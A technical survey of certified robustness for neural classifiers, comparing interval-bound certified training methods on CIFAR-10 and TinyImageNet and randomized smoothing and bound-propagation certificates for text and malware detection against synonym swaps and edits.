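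Training on intervals alone restricts the network too much. At 2/255, plain IBP networks classify about 67% to 71% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while adversarially trained networks of the same design reach about 88%. Current methods therefore combine the two kinds of training.

- SABR finds an adversarial example and propagates only a small box around it, instead of the whole perturbation set.
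- MTL-IBP adds the loss on an adversarial example, with weight 1 − α, to the interval loss, with weight α.
- CC-Dist, De Palma's method, also uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network learns to keep its internal features close to the teacher's, both on adversarial examples and at the limits of its intervals.
- AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, uses such a teacher more simply. The new network learns to give the same class probabilities on an adversarial example as the teacher gives on the original, and a separate interval loss keeps it certifiable.

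The combined losses no longer bound the attacker's worst case. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because a verifier computes them from the finished network.

The interval loss can have a small weight. AD-CERT uses 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.005 on TinyImageNet, but 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues found that lowering the weight at first improved both clean and certified accuracy, but below a certain point certified accuracy fell sharply.

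### Certified accuracy in 2026

Each cell gives the percentage of unaltered images classified correctly, followed by the percentage certified. Every method except SortNet uses CNN7, a network with seven convolutional and linear layers. For the four methods that Kaulen and colleagues tuned, the table shows the setting with the highest certified accuracy in their comparison with earlier work.

| Method | Source of the figures | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
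|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | De Palma | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
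| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

At 2/255, the four methods that mix adversarial and interval training are within a point of each other in certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist has the best clean accuracy in the table, but its certified accuracy is three points lower than MTL-IBP's. At 8/255, the mixed methods are barely better than plain IBP, which dates from 2018.

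Better verifiers could raise these numbers only slightly. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network classified 36.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 35.8%, so at most 0.9% of images could be robust but unproven. The gap is 3.3 points at 2/255 and 3.0 points on TinyImageNet. Any larger improvement has to come from networks that are harder to attack.

Certified training lowers clean accuracy substantially at the larger radius. AD-CERT's teacher for 8/255 classified 73.6% of unaltered images correctly, 20 points more than the certified network, and withstood AutoAttack on 42.0%, about 5 points more. But the verifier failed to certify the teacher on any of the first ten images.

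### How much of the progress is tuning

Many differences between published methods come from how carefully researchers tuned them. Kaulen and colleagues gave each of four methods 300 training runs per benchmark and searched automatically for good combinations of clean and certified accuracy. SABR gained the most. On TinyImageNet, its original paper reported 28.9% clean and 20.5% certified accuracy, and the search raised these to 40.6% and 28.9%. MTL-IBP had seemed to lead SABR by about seven points in certified accuracy on this benchmark, but after tuning the lead was less than two.

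Kaulen and colleagues recommend comparing methods across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, rather than by a single pair of accuracies. Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so one can appear to beat another only because it was tuned to a different balance. In their comparison, SABR tends to have better clean accuracy at small radii, and MTL-IBP better certified accuracy.

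A more serious problem is that researchers commonly tune on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did this too, to keep their results comparable, and then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a separate validation set. The new results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. They conclude that published figures substantially overstate how well these networks do on new images. The validation images came out of the training set, which may have left less data to train on and caused some of the drop.

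Small differences may also be due to random variation. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with three random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as 0.5 points, so they ignore differences smaller than that. AD-CERT's average lead over earlier certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is 0.37 points, which is below this cutoff. The evidence for a lead is somewhat better at 8/255, where three AD-CERT runs averaged 35.8% and MTL-IBP averaged 35.1%, but the MTL-IBP runs varied by 0.9 points. On TinyImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP network is 2.5 points ahead of AD-CERT at almost the same clean accuracy.

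Reruns by competitors can also be misleading. Melis and colleagues got 59.8% certified accuracy from CC-Dist at 2/255, while De Palma's six runs averaged 64.4%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in l_infinity

SortNet's lead at 8/255 comes from a different kind of network, whose certificate uses the Lipschitz constant L, measured in the l_infinity norm. Brau and colleagues give the certified radius for any lp norm as M/(2^(1/q)·L), where M is the margin and q is again the dual exponent. This is M/(2L) for l_infinity and M/(√2·L) for l2.

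An ordinary layer's Lipschitz constant in the l_infinity norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. A neuron with weights (3, 4), for example, has a constant of 7. Bringing the layer's constant down to 1 requires each neuron's absolute weights to add up to at most 1. Each neuron can then do little more than average its inputs, which severely limits the network.

For example, a network might have to distinguish a blank image with d pixels from an image in which one pixel is lit. These images differ by 1 in l_infinity, so the best possible certified radius is 1/2. If we light each pixel in turn, we can add up how much a neuron's output changes over the d trials. An input pixel's total is 1, since it changes only when it is lit. If a neuron's absolute weights add up to at most 1, its total can't exceed the largest total in the previous layer, and a ReLU can't increase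 it. Each class score therefore changes by at most 1 in total, however deep the network is, and the margin changes by at most 2.

At least one of the lit pixels must then change the margin by at most 2/d. The network must classify the images before and after this change differently, so its margin on one of them is at most 1/d. The certified radius there is at most 1/(2d), which is 0.04/255 for a CIFAR-10-sized image.

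An l_infinity-distance neuron avoids this problem. It stores a vector and outputs the l_infinity distance between that vector and its input, possibly with a constant added. If the input moves by ε, this distance changes by at most ε, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. In the example, the distance from the blank image is 0 or 1. A second layer can turn this distance s into the scores s and 1 − s. The margin is then 1 on every image, so the certified radius is the ideal 1/2.

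*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves general versions of both results. Ordinary Lipschitz networks can't give good l_infinity certificates on some datasets of on/off values, and two layers of distance neurons can represent any yes-or-no rule on such inputs.

Distance neurons are hard to train because the output depends only on the input with the largest difference, so the other inputs receive no gradient. The same paper therefore introduced SortNet, whose neurons sort the differences by size and take a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. A distance neuron is the special case that puts all the weight on the largest difference. A SortNet takes about as long to train as an ordinary network.

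SortNet certifies 4.6 points more than AD-CERT at 8/255 and also has higher clean accuracy, but it is 8 points behind at 2/255 and 10 points behind on TinyImageNet. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at the larger radius, and suggests future work on whether the teacher methods that helped ReLU networks might also improve SortNet.

### What interval analysis cannot prove

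The strongest known limit on IBP applies to a dataset of only three points. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) place the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line and label them negative, positive and negative. An ideal classifier would be robust at each point for any radius below 1, half the distance between neighbouring points.

A small network achieves this:

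f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes 1 − |x|, which is positive exactly when x lies between −1 and 1. But for inputs between −a and a, IBP gives each ReLU an interval from 0 to a, so its lower bound on f is 1 − 2a. IBP can therefore certify x = 0 only for radii below 0.5, because it treats the two ReLUs as if both could equal a at once.

Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network of any shape can avoid the problem completely. If the network is robust at every radius below 1, its output changes sign at −1 and at 1, so it must be exactly zero at both. They show that whenever a network gives the same output at two such points, the interval IBP computes for some smaller box strictly between them contains that output. Here that output is zero, so IBP can't certify the middle point at every radius below 1.

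The limit is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points with alternating labels lie a distance 2 apart. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, no such network lets IBP certify a radius α at all of them, even though a network with one hidden layer can always be robust at all of them. This threshold is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

These theorems don't fully explain why certified accuracy lags so far behind ordinary accuracy in deep networks, although Mirman and colleagues use them for that purpose. The three-point theorem only rules out a network that IBP can certify at every radius up to the halfway point. An earlier result, which they cite, shows that suitable networks can approximate any continuous function while keeping their interval bounds nearly exact, so some network must let IBP certify a radius of 0.99 for the three points. That network may be very large,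 and training is not guaranteed to find it, so the practical obstacle could be size or optimisation.

### Cost and scale compared with smoothing

An IBP certificate takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and a SortNet certificate takes one run. Branch and bound is much slower. Melis and colleagues needed about three days on part of an A100 graphics processor to check the CIFAR-10 test set for AD-CERT at 2/255, an average of 26 seconds per image, and ten hours at 8/255. Levine and Feizi's rerun of uniform smoothing took about 13 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so smoothing isn't necessarily slower than branch and bound, although the networks and hardware differ.

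A few difficult images take up much of the verification time. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, which cut the total for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing the best trade-offs. A network with certified training also needs only one run to classify an image when no certificate is needed, while a smoothed classifier always needs many.

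Smoothing has a clear advantage on large images. The largest benchmark in De Palma's paper is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. There, CC-Dist certified 14.1% of images at 1/255 and classified 28.6% of unaltered images correctly. Salman and colleagues converted an l2 certificate and, at almost exactly the same radius, certified 38.2% of full-size photographs and classified 54.6% of unaltered ones correctly. Small images are harder to recognise, which accounts for some of the difference, but the choice of network probably matters too. Most l_infinity work still uses the CNN7 design from 2021, while the largest l2 model from Hu and colleagues has two billion parameters, and the earlier Lipschitz networks they compare their models with have 136 and 236 million.

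On CIFAR-10, converted Gaussian certificates give state-of-the-art l_infinity robustness only at a radius of 2/255, and only for models trained with extra data, although *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still describes them as a route to state-of-the-art robustness. On full-size photographs, conversion remains the practical choice for radii around 1/255.

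## Smoothing text and other discrete sequences

A text or computer program is a sequence of discrete tokens, such as words, characters or bytes, so Gaussian and uniform noise don't apply to it directly. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del* that an lp ball around a string of bytes contains fractional values that no file can hold. The ball also leaves out the same string shifted by one position, which most people would call a small change.

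### Noise on word vectors

Language models turn each token into a vector of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. The simplest way to reuse the l2 certificate is to add Gaussian noise to these embeddings. The theorem still holds, but almost none of the vectors in the certified ball correspond to any text. An attacker can only choose among the embeddings of real words, and most of those may lie outside the ball.

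*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) measured the distances between the vectors of 65,713 words and those of their nearest neighbours in two common embeddings. In the GloVe embedding, an l2 radius of 0.2 covered about 7% of random insertions drawn from the three nearest words. In the embedding of the language model BERT, a radius of 2 covered about 53% of insertions drawn from the five nearest words and 11% from the nearest fifty.

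Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, add Gaussian noise in the network's hidden layers and hide the words that most influence the prediction. Their BERT model withstood TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, on 56.4% of film reviews, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary BERT model. However, the certificate covers a ball around the network's internal vectors, so it doesn't show how many words an attacker can change without altering the prediction.

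### The worst case for discrete noise

The alternative is to randomly change the tokens themselves. The proof then needs a discrete version of the worst-case argument. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives one for attackers limited in the l0 norm.

The noise keeps each entry of the input with probability α and otherwise replaces it with one of the other possible values, chosen at random. For pixel values with 256 levels and α = 0.2, each of the 255 other levels has probability 0.8/255 ≈ 0.0031. If the attacker changes one value, there are only three kinds of noisy copy: those with the original value in that position, those with the attacker's value, and those with any other value.

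| Value in the noisy copy | Probability from the original | Probability from the altered input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original value | 0.2 | 0.0031 | 64 |
| Any of the 254 remaining values | 0.797 | 0.797 | 1 |
| The attacker's value | 0.0031 | 0.2 | 1/64 |

For Gaussian noise, the ratio varies continuously and the worst classifier is a half-space. For discrete sequences, the ratio takes discrete values, so noisy copies can be grouped by their ratio. The worst classifier assigns class A to these groups, starting with the highest ratio, until their total probability reaches p_A. Usually only part of the last group is needed. This is a fractional knapsack problem, so taking the groups in this order gives the exact answer.

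With p_A = 0.8, the first group uses 0.2 of the capacity and adds only 0.003 to A's share of the vote on the altered input. The remaining 0.6 comes from the second group, where the ratio is 1, so it adds another 0.6. Class A therefore keeps at least 60.3% of the vote, and no change to a single value can alter the prediction. For two changes, the same calculation gives 44.6%, which is below half, so the certificate covers only one change.

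The result depends only on how many entries the attacker changes, not on which ones or by how much, so the defender can calculate in advance the p_A required for each radius. With this noise, certifying against one change requires a p_A above 0.697, two changes 0.854, three 0.979 and four 0.995. Lee and colleagues proved that these certificates are tight for base classifiers that may answer at random. They tested the method on images and molecules, where it gave larger l0 guarantees than earlier methods adapted from continuous inputs.

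### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words with related ones, because arbitrary replacements would make most sentences unreadable. The attacker has a fixed synonym table and may swap every word in the text at once. The table pairs words whose GloVe vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, after processing that moves antonyms apart.

SAFER gives each word a replacement set of up to K words and draws one of them at random, with equal probability. To build the set, it follows chains of synonyms (synonyms of synonyms, and so on) and keeps the K words most similar to the original. When the attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the replacement set changes too, but the old and new sets usually share many words. Let q be the share of the set that survives the worst possible swap. The noisy copies of the whole text then overlap by at least the product of the q values,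 and no class can gain or lose more of the vote than

q_X = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L,

where L is the number of words. With two classes, the prediction is safe if p_A exceeds ½ + q_X. This is the stepped argument again, with copies that only the original can produce, copies that both texts produce equally often, and copies that only the altered text can produce.

Suppose twenty words in a review have q = 0.99 and the rest have q = 1. The product of the q values is 0.818, so p_A must exceed 0.682. If the twenty words have q = 0.95 instead, the product is 0.358 and no value of p_A is large enough. Long texts can therefore be certified only if nearly all the replacement sets overlap almost completely. Many sets overlap perfectly, because all the words in a chain of synonyms share one replacement set when the chain has at most K words. Swapping one of these words for another doesn't change the noise.

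A larger K closes more of these chains, but it also includes words further from the original meaning. Ye and colleagues measured the trade-off on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, with a small convolutional network.

| Size limit K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered reviews | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

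The best interval method at the time certified 79.7%. SAFER needs only the model's outputs, so it also works with BERT, where it certified 87.4% of reviews. An ordinary BERT model classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly but only 20.1% under attack. On Amazon product reviews, SAFER certified 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for the best interval method.

The guarantee covers only substitutions in the synonym table. When Moon and colleagues attacked a SAFER-trained BERT model, it withstood TextFooler on only 23.8% of IMDB reviews, and an attack using the WordNet dictionary on 30.9%. These results are consistent with the 87.4% because the attacks choose replacements from their own lists. A defender who can't control the attacker's vocabulary should expect results closer to the lower figures.

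Zhang and colleagues changed the noise so that close synonyms are more likely than distant ones. They rank each word's synonyms by similarity, and the certificate limits the sum of the ranks the attacker uses. With their strongest noise and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the formula gives a radius of 195, enough to replace every word of a 50-word text with any of its three closest synonyms. The formula treats ranks as positions on a line, where three steps and then two more always make five. But each word has its own ranking. If "excellent" is third in the list for "good", the second-closest synonym of "excellent" may not be anywhere near fifth in that list, so it isn't clear that the radius is valid.

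### Random masking

If the attacker may replace words with anything at all, no synonym table helps. Masking handles this case by hiding most of the text. It keeps k of the n words, chosen at random, and replaces the others with a blank marker. When none of the kept words is one the attacker changed, the noisy copy is exactly the same as before. For r changed words, this happens with probability

C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

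where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The vote can shift by at most one minus this probability, which we can call Δ, so the prediction is safe if p_A exceeds ½ + Δ.

If each noisy copy of a 100-word text keeps 10 words, then after three changes to the text, 72.7% of the copies contain no changed word, so Δ is 0.273 and p_A must exceed 0.773. With six changes, p_A must exceed 0.978. With seven, Δ is 0.533, and even a unanimous vote can't be certified.

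Levine and Feizi introduced this method for images, where it hides pixels instead of words. If it keeps 1% of the pixels, the certificate can cover arbitrary changes to at most about 69 pixels, whatever the size of the image. An l2 radius of 2.0 covers arbitrary changes to only one pixel. But the classifier has to recognise the image from the remaining pixels, about ten in a CIFAR-10 image and 500 in an ImageNet photograph.

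Masking has a slightly weaker certificate formula than the random replacement of Lee and colleagues. If both keep 20% of the values in an image, certifying three changes requires a p_A of 0.988 under masking and 0.979 under replacement, and only replacement can certify a fourth. However, masked images should be easier to classify, because masking shows which values are genuine, while random replacements look like real data.

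### Insertions and word order

A masking certificate compares the original and altered texts position by position. Inserting a word at the start shifts every later word by one position, so all of them count as changed. The certificate is therefore useless against this attack, which is easy to carry out.

Zhang and colleagues tried to cover insertion and deletion by splitting each into two parts, one that changes some word vectors and one that moves words to new positions. They smooth the vector changes with Gaussian noise for insertions and by randomly blanking words for deletions. For both, they smooth the moves by shuffling the text. The prediction is safe if each part stays within its own radius.

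Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) showed in *CERT-ED* that the radius for moved words is too small to cover even one arbitrary deletion or insertion in a text of more than two words. For example, deleting the first of 100 words moves the other 99 by one place each and a blank by 99 places to the end, a total of 198, but the largest radius the formula can give is 100.

Dropping the limit on moved words seems to fix the problem for deletions. The method shuffles the whole text for both deletions and insertions, so the original word order can't affect the distribution of shuffled texts or the vote. For insertions a second problem remains, because the distance between two word vectors can be larger than any l2 radius in the reported experiments.

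The table shows the BERT results of Zhang and colleagues, at the best of three noise levels.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT, unaltered texts | SAFER, synonyms | Text-CRS, synonyms | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 93.7% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon (reviews) | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 91.5% | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

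These certified accuracies look almost too good, and they are reported without a radius. Plots in the same paper show certified accuracy falling as the radius grows, so the reported figures probably include every correct prediction with a certificate of any radius. Each figure also comes from 500 texts, so its standard error is about one point, which may explain why some certified accuracies exceed the ordinary accuracy.

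The paper's summary also reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on texts altered by five real attacks, 64 points above earlier work. Most of this gap exists because SAFER scores zero on the four attacks it wasn't designed to cover. On TextFooler, which it does cover, the averages are 88.0% and 86.5%.

The reordering column shows that BERT still got 94.4% on news topics and 91.8% on film reviews with all the words shuffled. These tasks hardly depend on word order, so they can tolerate noise that would ruin a translation.

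### Random deletion

RS-Del certifies robustness in edit distance directly, using noise even simpler than masking. It deletes each token independently with probability p_del and closes the gaps. Deletion alone is enough to certify against substitutions, insertions and deletions, because two texts that differ by a few edits become identical once the differing tokens are gone.

Let m be the top class's share of the vote on the original text, and v the share it needs to win, normally one half. Suppose first that the attacker substitutes r tokens.

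1. With probability p_del^r, the noise deletes all r of the original tokens that the attacker replaces.
2. The other noisy copies make up a share 1 − p_del^r. Even if every one of them voted for the top class, at least m − (1 − p_del^r) of its votes would come from copies without those tokens.
3. Each such copy is equally likely to arise from the altered text, by deleting the attacker's tokens instead. Those votes are therefore safe.
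4. The prediction holds if m − 1 + p_del^r is at least v. Solving for r gives the certified radius,

r = log(1 + v − m) / log(p_del), rounded down.

For m = 0.95 and v = 0.5, the certified radius is 5 edits when the noise deletes 90% of tokens and 59 when it deletes 99%.

Insertions are slightly less harmful. With probability p_del^r, the noise removes all r inserted tokens and leaves an ordinary noisy copy of the original, so the top class keeps at least p_del^r · m. Deletions alone do much less harm, because the classifier already works on texts with most of their tokens missing.

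| Edits allowed | Radius before rounding | 90% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mixture | log(1 + v − m) / log(p_del) | 5 | 59 |
| Insertions only | log(v/m) / log(p_del) | 6 | 63 |
| Deletions only | log((1 − m)/(1 − v)) / log(p_del) | 21 | 229 |

For mixed edits, the proof uses the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts. Every noisy copy drawn from this shared part can arise from either text. The proof counts only those copies and ignores any other votes for the top class, so the bound is valid but loose. Finding the exact worst case would require the probability of every possible noisy copy, and a short copy such as "the" can arise from many different deletions. Huang and colleagues considered this calculation insurmountable for edit distance.

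Against substitutions alone, the formula is the same as for masking each token independently with the same probability. Random deletion therefore adds protection against insertions and deletions without reducing the radius for substitutions, if the classifier classifies shortened texts as well as masked ones.

### Malware

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where the input is the raw bytes of a Windows program. Attacks on such detectors can insert bytes, so edit distance is a reasonable measure of the attacker's effort. As the base classifier, they used MalConv, a convolutional network, and retrained it on files with most of their bytes deleted.

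| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

The maximum radius, reached when the vote is unanimous, is log(½)/log(p_del), which is 6 bytes at 90% deletion, 68 at 99%, 138 at 99.5% and 692 at 99.9%. Every median in the table is at this maximum or within 1% of it. The votes on a typical file are therefore almost unanimous, and only a higher deletion rate could allow a larger certified radius.

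On Sleipnir2, RS-Del reached a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, using only about a thousand runs of the network per file. At 99.5% deletion, the median radius was only about 0.06% of the file, but small edits matter in this field. When Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of detection rules on a sample of VTFeed files, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches, so an attacker could evade most of those rules within that radius.

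Attackers want malware to pass as harmless and have little reason to make harmless files look malicious. The defender can therefore lower v for the malicious class. At 99.5% deletion, this raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. By the formula, this means flagging a file when only about 5% of its noisy copies are classified as malicious. Harmless files then need about 95% of the vote, and their radius can't exceed about 11 bytes.

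Huang and colleagues tested six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, and four of them went well beyond the certified distance. RS-Del still had the lowest attack success rate against four of the six. Its certificate covers many altered files that would no longer run, so the true robustness may be greater. If the attacker edits whole instructions, a defender can exclude some of these files by treating each machine instruction as one token.

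### Which texts survive heavy deletion

CERT-ED applies the same noise to natural language and extends the certificate to more than two classes. Its base classifier is RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on texts with words deleted. Each cell in the last three columns gives the accuracy on unaltered texts and the median certified radius in words.

| Dataset and task | Average words | Ordinary accuracy | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
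|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, four topics | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| SpamAssassin, spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
| SatNews, satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |

Length partly explains this. At 99% deletion, an average AG News item has 0.4 words left, and the classifier does no better than guessing among four topics. An average SatNews article still has about four words.

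The loss of accuracy from deletion also depends on the task. IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails have almost the same average length, but at 95% deletion the spam filter loses 0.2 points of accuracy, while the sentiment classifier loses nearly 8. Signs of spam or satire tend to occur throughout a text, so a dozen random words usually include some. The sentiment of a review may depend on one adjective or a "not", which the noise will probably delete.

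Edit distance is also a poor fit for sentiment classification, because a single substitution can reverse the correct label. Synonym tables suit this task better because they leave out such substitutions. Deletion is better suited to spam and malware detection, since a few edits rarely turn a fraudulent email into an honest one.

The CERT-ED certificates use 4,000 noisy copies and allow a 5% chance of error, much more than the 0.1% usual for images. A stricter limit would reduce the certified radius only slightly when the vote is nearly unanimous. With 4,000 unanimous copies, the largest radius at 90% deletion is still 6 words if the allowed error is cut to 0.1%.

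Deletion also had better accuracy and larger certified sets than RanMASK, a masking method for text by Zeng and colleagues, on four of the five datasets. The exception was AG News, which has short texts. At 95% noise on IMDB, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50.0%, chance level, while CERT-ED's was 85.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that long runs of blanks confuse the network. Deletion is also faster because its noisy copies are shorter. Certifying an IMDB review took 3.3 seconds with deletion and 13.3 seconds with masking.

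Real attacks on text usually change more words than these radii allow. At 90% deletion, the IMDB classifier withstood TextFooler on 54.0% of reviews, compared with 8.0% for ordinary RoBERTa, although its median certificate covers only two edits. Against two attacks that also insert words, RanMASK did better on IMDB than CERT-ED, even though RanMASK's certificate doesn't cover insertions. Many attacks ran out of time, which probably helped RanMASK because it is slower and could process fewer of their queries.

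### Deletion rates that depend on length

Long texts tolerate more deletion than short ones, so one deletion rate does not suit a whole dataset. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the rate depend on the length of the text. This raises the familiar problem of input-dependent noise, because an attacker who inserts a word also changes the deletion rate.

The proof handles this by again using probability ratios that take discrete values. When the two texts have different deletion rates, a noisy copy's probability changes by a factor that depends on how many tokens it keeps. The worst-case classifier therefore fills its votes in order of the number of kept tokens. Each pattern of deletions can't be split, so this is a bounded knapsack problem rather than a fractional one. Because the deletion rate depends only on length, the method can check every combination of insertions,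 deletions and substitutions within the radius without listing the altered texts.

On four language tasks, AdaptDel enlarged the median certified set by up to 30 orders of magnitude with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude amounts to only about four more edits, because each extra edit in the CERT-ED results multiplies the number of certified texts by roughly ten million with a vocabulary of about 50,000 words.

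## Bounding text models over synonyms and edits

Smoothing a text classifier takes hundreds or thousands of runs per text, and the certificate holds only with high probability. Bound propagation can cover some of the same changes with certainty in about two runs. The defender has to enclose all the altered texts in a set that the network's layers can process.

### A box around the synonyms

Swapping a word for a synonym replaces one embedding in the network's input with another. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with "film" at (1, 1), "movie" at (3, 2) and "picture" at (2, 4). The smallest box around these points runs from 1 to 3 in the first dimension and from 1 to 4 in the second. The defender builds such a box for every word in the text, then applies interval bound propagation (IBP) to the boxes as they would to an l_infinity ball.

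The box also contains points that don't correspond to any word, such as (3, 1). A neuron that subtracts the first coordinate from the second gives 0 for "film", −1 for "movie" and 2 for "picture", but ranges from −2 to 3 over the whole box. If the prediction changes only when the neuron falls below −1.5, no synonym can change the prediction, but IBP can't certify this because its lower bound is −2.

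In return, the boxes cover every combination of synonyms at once. A 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found that the median IMDB film review had 10³¹ versions under their synonym lists. Each list contained up to eight close neighbours of a word, and they used a language model to rule out swaps that made the text much less likely.

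Giving all synonyms the same embedding seems simpler, since no swap could then affect the network, but Jia and colleagues found that it merges too many words because synonyms form long chains. One group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They instead relied on certified training and added a trainable layer that moves the word vectors before the boxes are drawn, so that synonyms fill their box better. Without this layer, they certified at most 52.2% of reviews with a convolutional network (CNN).

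The table gives their results on IMDB and on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The bag-of-words models ignore word order, and the LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time.

| Data | Model | Certified after ordinary training | Certified after certified training | Correct under attack after certified training |
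|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Bag of words | 0.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| IMDB | CNN | 0.1% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 0.0% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| SNLI | Bag of words | 2.3% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| SNLI | Attention between the sentences | 1.4% | 72.4% | 73.7% |

The last two columns are close, so the boxes lose little after certified training. Certified training did lower ordinary accuracy, from 89% to 81% for the CNN on IMDB. That network got only 86% of its own training reviews right, and making it larger didn't help. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours. These results aren't directly comparable with SAFER's, because SAFER uses a different synonym table.

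### When the attacker can change only a few symbols

A box for every word lets the attacker change the whole text, which is too pessimistic if the limit is two or three changes. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used a tighter shape for this case. (This is a different Huang from the author of the random deletion work.)

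For a single swap, the region is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the original sentence and every sentence that differs from it by one allowed swap. For up to δ swaps, each altered sentence is first moved δ times as far from the original. When δ = 2, a sentence with two swaps lies halfway between two of the moved points, so the hull contains it.

A linear function on a hull takes its lowest and highest values at corners. The method therefore runs the network's first layer on every corner, records each neuron's lowest and highest values, and uses ordinary boxes to bound the rest of the network. For the neuron in the "film" example, this gives the exact range of −1 to 2.

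The experiments used CNNs with one convolutional layer on AG News and on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. Each typo replaced a character with one from a neighbouring key. In the table, "robust" means that the prediction was correct for every allowed change, checked by trying them all.

| Data and attacker's limit | Ordinary training: accuracy, robust | Adversarial training: accuracy, robust | Certified training: accuracy, robust |
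|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typos | 79.8%, 10.3% | 79.0%, 25.8% | 74.2%, 73.1% |
| SST, 3 synonyms | 84.8%, 69.8% | 85.0%, 74.6% | 81.7%, 76.5% |
| AG News, 2 typos | 89.5%, 65.1% | 90.5%, 81.6% | 87.6%, 87.1% |

Against typos in SST, the adversarially trained network withstood a standard attack on 74.9% of sentences, nearly three times the share on which it was truly robust. IBP certified nearly as many sentences as the exhaustive check for the networks with certified training, but far fewer for the others, partly because synonyms can lie far apart in an ordinary embedding. An embedding that places synonyms close together let IBP certify up to 33.2% more sentences, even with ordinary training.

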